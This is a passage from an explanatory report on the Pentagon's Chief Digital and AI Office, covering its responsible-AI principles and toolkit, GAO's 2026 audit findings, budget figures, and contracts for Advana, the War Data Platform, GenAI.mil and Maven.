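- **Responsible:** people exercise judgment and remain accountable for what AI does.
- **Equitable:** developers take steps to reduce unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** staff can understand and audit how a system works.
- **Reliable:** a system has defined uses, and testing shows that it is safe and effective for them.
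- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off.

According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report to Congress, Hicks reaffirmed the principles in May 2021 and set six priority areas for applying them, including governance, the trust of military users, and the workforce. In June 2022 the department turned these areas into 64 "lines of effort" in its *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* and assigned each one to an organization. The CDAO would write the guidance and policy, while the department's components would do much of the practical work and had to find the people and resources for it themselves. One of the first tasks the components completed was choosing officials to lead the work.

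The plan also called for practical tools. In November 2023 the CDAO released the Responsible AI Toolkit, an online process for checking a project against the principles. The DoD Inspector General noted that the office describes the toolkit as "voluntary". The toolkit's main assessment, SHIELD, is named after the initials of its six stages.

As an invented example, suppose a Navy team is building a model to predict which helicopter gearboxes will fail, so that mechanics can replace them early. The team would go through the stages like this:

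1. **Set foundations.** The team enters the model's purpose, users and data, along with the principles and rules that apply. It also records possible problems. Here, nearly all the training data comes from helicopters in humid climates, so the model may miss failures in the desert.
2. **Hone operationalizations.** The team turns that worry into a test. The model must catch at least 95 of every 100 failures in each climate.
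3. **Improve and innovate.** The team collects desert data and retrains the model.
4. **Evaluate status.** The model now catches 97 of 100 failures in humid climates but only 88 in the desert, so the concern stays open.
5. **Log for traceability.** The team records the results and its decision to keep the model away from desert squadrons for now.
6. **Detect via continuous monitoring.** Once mechanics are using the model, the team tracks missed failures and reopens the assessment if they increase.

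At the end, the team has a written record of its concerns, tests and decisions that a program manager or reviewer can examine, but it doesn't have official approval to deploy the model. The record also leaves out any risk that nobody thought of. Because the toolkit is voluntary, a team can skip it or deploy a model with unresolved concerns.

The CDAO released a version for generative AI in December 2024. Generative AI is harder to test because a chatbot can give many different answers to the same question, and there may be no single correct one.

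Some evidence suggests that the department's responsible-AI tools outlasted the 2025 reorganization. CDAO officials told GAO that one branch of the office planned to collect lessons from them. A Marine Corps official told the auditors that the tools weren't available on classified systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the GAO report. Neither statement shows how many teams use the toolkit or whether it stayed online when the office moved its website to SI.mil in November 2026.

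Its official standing is also unclear. Hegseth's memo doesn't mention or cancel the 2020 principles, and GAO still treated the 2022 plan as current guidance nine months later. The order to rewrite existing AI policy could change that.

### GAO's 2026 review of responsible AI

GAO's October 2026 report is the most direct outside check on this work. GAO began the audit in September 2024 and surveyed 10 components: the five military services, three defense agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one AI project. The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, and GAO updated its project descriptions through March 2026.

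In 2023 the department authorized 10 responsible-AI positions at the CDAO, including an AI ethicist. The most striking finding is that only three were filled as of February 2026. Oliverio (2026) highlighted this figure for Defense News in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. It covers only the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, though the article's summary could give the impression that the entire CDAO had three employees. CDAO officials provided the figure themselves, so it is hard to dismiss as an outsider's misunderstanding. They added that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring after its move to Research and Engineering.

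Coordination had also broken down. The Responsible AI Working Council, where components were supposed to solve shared problems, didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including the generative AI toolkit. Bot Mutiny reported that officials from four components said the council could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning from other components while it set up its own oversight. The lapse began more than a year before Hegseth's strategy, so it can't have been caused by the strategy.

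In April 2026, nearly four years after the department adopted the 2022 plan, the CDAO's records listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as incomplete. The other 35 were presumably finished, but the count gives easy and difficult tasks equal weight. Appointing an official to lead the work is one line of effort, and building a testing tool might be another.

Seven of the 10 survey respondents said someone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know, according to EconoTimes. Six had identified operational risks and four had not. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the department's responsible-AI priorities. But nine of the components had at least begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance.

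These answers come from the components' own officials and cover 10 of at least 378 projects across the department. GAO warned that they can't be generalized to the other projects. Nearly all the survey work predates the January 2026 strategy, so the answers can't show how the new policy has changed practice.

GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter that sets out its responsibilities and how often it meets, and that the office deal with the staffing needs of the Responsible AI Division. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act on the earlier recommendations about collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026.

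The department agreed to both recommendations in an email. GAO lists them as open and has given no completion date. DefenseScoop, which covered the 2023 workforce audit in detail, does not appear to have published a story on this one.

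## What budget papers and contract notices show about spending and buying

Research money tied to the CDAO came to about $811 million in fiscal 2025. The Pentagon asked for almost $4.1 billion for fiscal 2027. Most of the increase would go to joint command-and-control software, including Maven, and to Alpha-1, a program that provides services for developing AI.

A budget request is what the administration asks Congress for, and an enacted sum is what Congress approves. A contract's ceiling is the most the government may spend under it. The government commits, or "obligates," the money as it places orders, so a contract with a large ceiling can result in little or no spending.

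### The budget from 2023 to 2027

The office's research money is spread over several budget lines, whose names and contents change. HigherGov, a commercial site that compiles federal budget and contract data, tracks the main line. Congress enacted $278.3 million for it in fiscal 2023, and the department requested $615.2 million for fiscal 2024, according to HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)*. HigherGov's page for the following year lists $615.2 million as the enacted amount for 2024, but that figure is probably a placeholder because it matches the request to the thousand dollars.

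For fiscal 2025 the department requested $371.8 million and later recorded $330.3 million. It was the first full year the armed forces had spent under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly extends the previous year's funding, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

In fiscal 2026 the main line fell to $9.1 million, which looks like a cut of 97 percent. In fact, the department had changed what it counted there. It put Advana and several other projects into a new line for software, described in HigherGov's *Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities*, and Alpha-1's separate line grew. The table uses figures from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the official list of research budgets, in millions of dollars:

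| Research line | 2025 recorded | 2026 enacted | 2026 one-time money | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO main line | 330.3 | 9.1 | 5.0 | 11.2 |
| CDAO intelligence line | 10.3 | – | – | – |
| CDAO management line | 8.9 | – | – | – |
| Alpha-1 | 48.5 | 395.9 | 250.0 | 1,469.8 |
| Joint command and control | 413.2 | 293.6 | 275.0 | 2,109.9 |
| Enterprise platforms, including Advana | – | 387.2 | – | 481.8 |
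| **Sum** | **811.3** | **1,085.8** | **530.0** | **4,072.7** |

The sums are not an official budget for the office. They include command-and-control money because the CDAO leads that work, as HigherGov's *JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities* explains. They exclude any money the office gets from non-research accounts.

The department asked for $402.8 million for the new software line in fiscal 2026, and Congress approved $387.2 million, about 4 percent less.

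The one-time money comes from the 2025 reconciliation law, which Congress passed separately from the annual defense budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the department had obligated only half of its share almost a year after the law passed. The Alpha-1 request for 2027 includes another $500 million in reconciliation money. That part is less certain because leading Republican appropriators had resisted another reconciliation bill, as Lackey (2026) pointed out in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*.

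It's also unclear what the Pentagon would buy with the larger Alpha-1 budget. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that the department planned an "AI Arsenal" of computing centers. The largest would be on military land and draw at least 100 megawatts each. He didn't give a price or a budget line, so any link between the centers and Alpha-1 is a guess.

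The small management budget line paid for the Responsible AI Toolkit and the division that maintains it. That line fell from $12.4 million in fiscal 2023 to a request of zero in fiscal 2026, according to HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*. The budget description refers to "consolidating" the work elsewhere, so the department may still be paying for it, but the spending is harder to follow. Most of the division's authorized jobs were vacant at the time.

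The department's total request for AI covers the military services and other agencies as well as the CDAO, so it differs from the figures above. It was $1.8 billion in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, held flat by a deal between Congress and the White House to cap spending, according to DefenseScoop's *Why the Pentagon didn’t request higher funding for AI in fiscal 2025* (2024).

### The abolished technology directorate

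The fiscal 2026 papers also contained the remark that led DefenseScoop to report the end of the office's technology directorate. The directorate was allocated more than $340 million in fiscal 2024, equal to over half of what the department had requested for the CDAO's main research line that year.

A CDAO official told DefenseScoop that the closure was one of several "organization efficiencies" and would have "minimal mission impact" because the other directorates had their own technical staff. MeriTalk received the same sentence about efficiencies, so the explanation was probably a prepared statement.

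The official would not say where the money had gone, but much of it may have continued under other names. The department rearranged the office's budget lines in the same year, and the total for the research lines in the table grew. But no public document shows which offices received the old directorate's $340 million, and the official gave DefenseScoop no estimate of how much the closure had saved.

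### Advana and the $15 billion that nobody spent

In June 2021 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchases for other agencies, gave Booz Allen Hamilton a five-year contract to maintain and expand the Advana platform. DefenseScoop articles from September 2024 to August 2026 have repeatedly put the contract's value at $647 million. The correct figure is $674 million, as Booz Allen (2021) announced, and Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* and Washington Technology's *Pentagon halts $15B Advana recompete draft solicitation* give the same number. Someone at DefenseScoop probably swapped two digits, and the site then repeated the mistake by reusing its background paragraphs.

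Advana grew faster than its designers expected, from about 20,000 users in 2021 to more than 72,000 by 2023, Defense One reported. The load strained the system, and in June 2024 the CDAO paused development to strengthen it.

That September, Plumb announced a plan to spend up to $15 billion over 10 years on follow-on contracts. The office would approve many companies and let them compete for orders, instead of relying on one main contractor. Bonnie Evangelista, then the acting acquisition deputy, told reporters that a company could qualify by doing a single piece of the work well, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO unveils new 10-year, $15B Advana recompete plan*. Her colleague Garrett Berntsen argued that the list had to stay open to newcomers, because a 10-year contract with a fixed list would leave the department with "the companies from 10 years ago." The officials did not yet know how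 many companies they wanted.

The office published a draft of the contract, the AAMAC, in November 2024 but canceled it in July 2025, so the department awarded none of the $15 billion. DefenseScoop's *Future of Advana data platform unclear* reported that a short cancellation notice described the program as "currently on hold". When asked why, a defense official said only that Advana "continues to mature" and that the department would seek industry support in the coming months.

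Current and former officials told Defense One a month later that staff losses and canceled consulting contracts had crippled the upgrade. One said the department had cut contract staff by 80 percent. Another person familiar with the matter attributed the contractor reductions to "normal contract transitions", and a defense official called claims of dysfunction "unfounded". The unnamed critics give a plausible explanation for the delay, but no official has publicly blamed the cancellation on staff cuts. Booz Allen remained under contract until early 2027, which kept the platform running while its successor was undecided.

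### The War Data Platform and Accenture

When Advana became the War Data Platform in January 2026, the comptroller was to take back the financial management tools, while Research and Engineering kept control of the platform.

In July, DefenseScoop's *Post-Advana rebrand, Accenture selected for $821M War Data Platform integration deal* made public the first big purchase for the new platform. Citing contract-tracking sites and three unnamed sources, it reported that Accenture Federal Services had won a five-year order worth up to $821 million. Accenture referred DefenseScoop to the CDAO, a Pentagon official referred it to GSA, and GSA did not reply. Officials eventually confirmed the ceiling and said GSA had made the award on June 25.

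The contract record on HigherGov lists three very different amounts for the same order:

- $821.3 million is the ceiling if the government uses all four one-year extensions.
- $150 million is the value of the current award, which runs to July 2027.
- $102,200 is what the government had obligated when the record was last updated on June 30, before work began.

An unnamed former senior defense official called the award "bewildering" in DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny*. The official argued that the department had hired the same kind of consulting firm that had produced Advana's problems, on the cost-plus terms the administration wanted to abandon. Under a cost-plus contract, the government reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee, so it bears most of the risk if the work takes longer than planned, whereas the contractor bears that risk under a fixed-price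 contract.

The Pentagon answered that more than 50 companies were eligible to compete and that the order requires measurable results within six months. It said the team would use mixed pricing in the first year and then move to fixed prices. HigherGov lists five bids and classifies the order as cost-plus with a performance-based fee, which supports part of each side's account. The promised change to fixed prices is the easiest claim to check later, because the contract record should show the new pricing type.

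Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked why earlier contracts "that add up to billions" had not produced integrated military data. His question is fair, but the total is hard to match with Advana's known contracts, because the Booz Allen award was worth well under $1 billion and the $15 billion plan produced no awards. Jensen may have been counting other data programs.

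### The platform's role in the audit

The department has failed eight times to get a clean opinion, an auditor's conclusion that its accounts as a whole are fairly stated. It aims to get one for fiscal 2028. In *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform*, Vincent (2026) reported in November that officials planned to reach that goal without first repairing all the old accounting systems. Jules Hurst, the comptroller, told her that modernizing them in two years was "not feasible".

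The department copies data from 70 critical systems into the War Data Platform. Databricks software combines the data, and Palantir's Foundry then compares transactions between systems. Suppose a purchasing system records a $5,000 payment and the general ledger shows $50,000. The platform can flag the mismatch, but staff still have to find the invoice and decide which number is right. If both systems contain the same wrong figure, comparing them won't reveal the error.

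Two recent results offer only limited evidence that the approach works. In September the platform received a clean "SOC-1 Type 2" opinion, according to Newsroom America, which reposted the department's announcement. This type of opinion covers whether a service's financial controls worked over a period of time, not the accounts of the organizations that use the service. In November, Hurst said that clean opinions now covered about 56 percent of the department's assets, a majority for the first time. He didn't say how much of that progress came from the platform, and the department also cut the number of separate opinions from 25 to eight.

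### How companies sell AI to the office

The CDAO has several ways to buy from companies that don't usually work for the military. One is Tradewinds, its online marketplace, where companies submit short video pitches. Once reviewers approve a pitch, any office in the department can negotiate a purchase without running a new competition, though approval doesn't guarantee a sale. The buying office pays from its own budget. The CDAO also uses the site to ask industry questions, including one about generative AI, MeriTalk reported.

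Open DAGIR, which Plumb introduced in 2024, addresses the later problem of making products from different companies work together. The government owns the data and infrastructure, and companies supply applications that run on them. If one company's planning tool performs poorly, the department can replace it without rebuilding the database. The first program to use the approach was the military's planned command network, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. Open DAGIR has no research budget line under its own name, so the programs that adopt it presumably pay for the applications their users can access.

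The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell arranges and pays for smaller-scale trials of generative AI for particular military and office tasks. The first users are the people taking part. After a successful trial, the department still needs a contract and a budget to pay for it before the rest of its staff can use the product.

Stanley told Congress that the office had cut the time needed for some awards "from years to as little as 45 days", but he gave no average. These awards were other transaction agreements, which are exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules.

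### The AI companies and GenAI.mil

In July 2025 the office awarded contracts to the AI developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for "advanced AI capabilities", including software agents, MeriTalk reported. The contracts allowed orders of up to $200 million each, or $800 million in total, but did not guarantee the companies that amount. The office was buying prototypes and access to models, which it could offer to other parts of the department.

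In early 2026, the department and Anthropic publicly disputed contract terms. Hegseth had already ordered officials, in his January strategy, to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, and argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that existing models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that the law had not kept up with what AI makes possible in surveillance. The department labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. For the CDAO, the dispute meant that a developer's usage policy could limit which models it could buy.

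GenAI.mil gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. Military personnel, civilian employees and contract staff can use it, including for sensitive unclassified information, according to the CDAO's website. The fiscal 2027 request includes continued support for the platform, GovCIO Media reported, but the research budget has no line with its name, so its full cost is hard to separate from other spending.

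The number of users has risen quickly, from more than 1.2 million in May 2026, according to Stanley, to over 1.6 million in June (CDAO, 2026). The June figure counts everyone who has ever used the platform, including people who tried it once, so it can only go up. When the total passed one million, users had entered nearly 40 million prompts, an average of about 40 each. A small group of heavy users could be raising that average.

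More than 30,000 people had received training by May, about one for every 40 users. Stanley also said staff had deployed over 60,000 AI agents and credited the agents with improving effectiveness and reducing costs, but his statement contains no measurements of either. Better evidence would compare task times and staff errors with and without the tool.

### Maven as a purchase

The department signed its first contract with Palantir for the Maven Smart System in May 2024, with a ceiling of $480 million over five years. A year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 because it expected future demand. In March 2026, Feinberg made Maven a program of record, which gives it a more secure place in the budget.

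The department's requests rose immediately as a result. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) reports that planned spending on the program that pays for Maven was $103 million in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in fiscal 2026. The department then asked for more than $2 billion for fiscal 2027 and planned to request over $1.9 billion in each of the next four years. This money is probably part of the command-and-control line in the table above, so the two sums should not be added.

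More than $1.5 billion of the 2027 request would expand access to Maven. That one-year sum exceeds the five-year ceiling on Palantir's contract, so the department would probably need to raise the ceiling again or sign a new contract. The wider program would buy software licenses, engineering work and cloud computing, and pay other companies to build applications that run on Maven. The users would be the combatant commands, the Joint Staff, the National Guard Bureau and the military services. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to tell DefenseScoop more about the "AI-Enabled Headquarters" initiative behind the increase.

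Central funding would also change who pays for AI software. Commands often buy it with operations money, so it competes with training and maintenance, as Lackey explained in July 2026. The war with Iran had drained those accounts, and the White House's request for emergency funds contained no dedicated money for AI software. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells planning software to the commands. He acknowledged the company's commercial interest, but his account helps explain why the commands would welcome centrally funded licenses.

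Stanley told Congress that Maven had over 50,000 users. He said that Maven and the War Data Platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in the Iran war and had cut targeting times "from days into seconds". Later in the statement, he said the time needed to synchronize targeting in the region had fallen "from weeks to hours". He may have been describing different steps, but he didn't define either one. He also gave no figures on how often the systems identified targets correctly.
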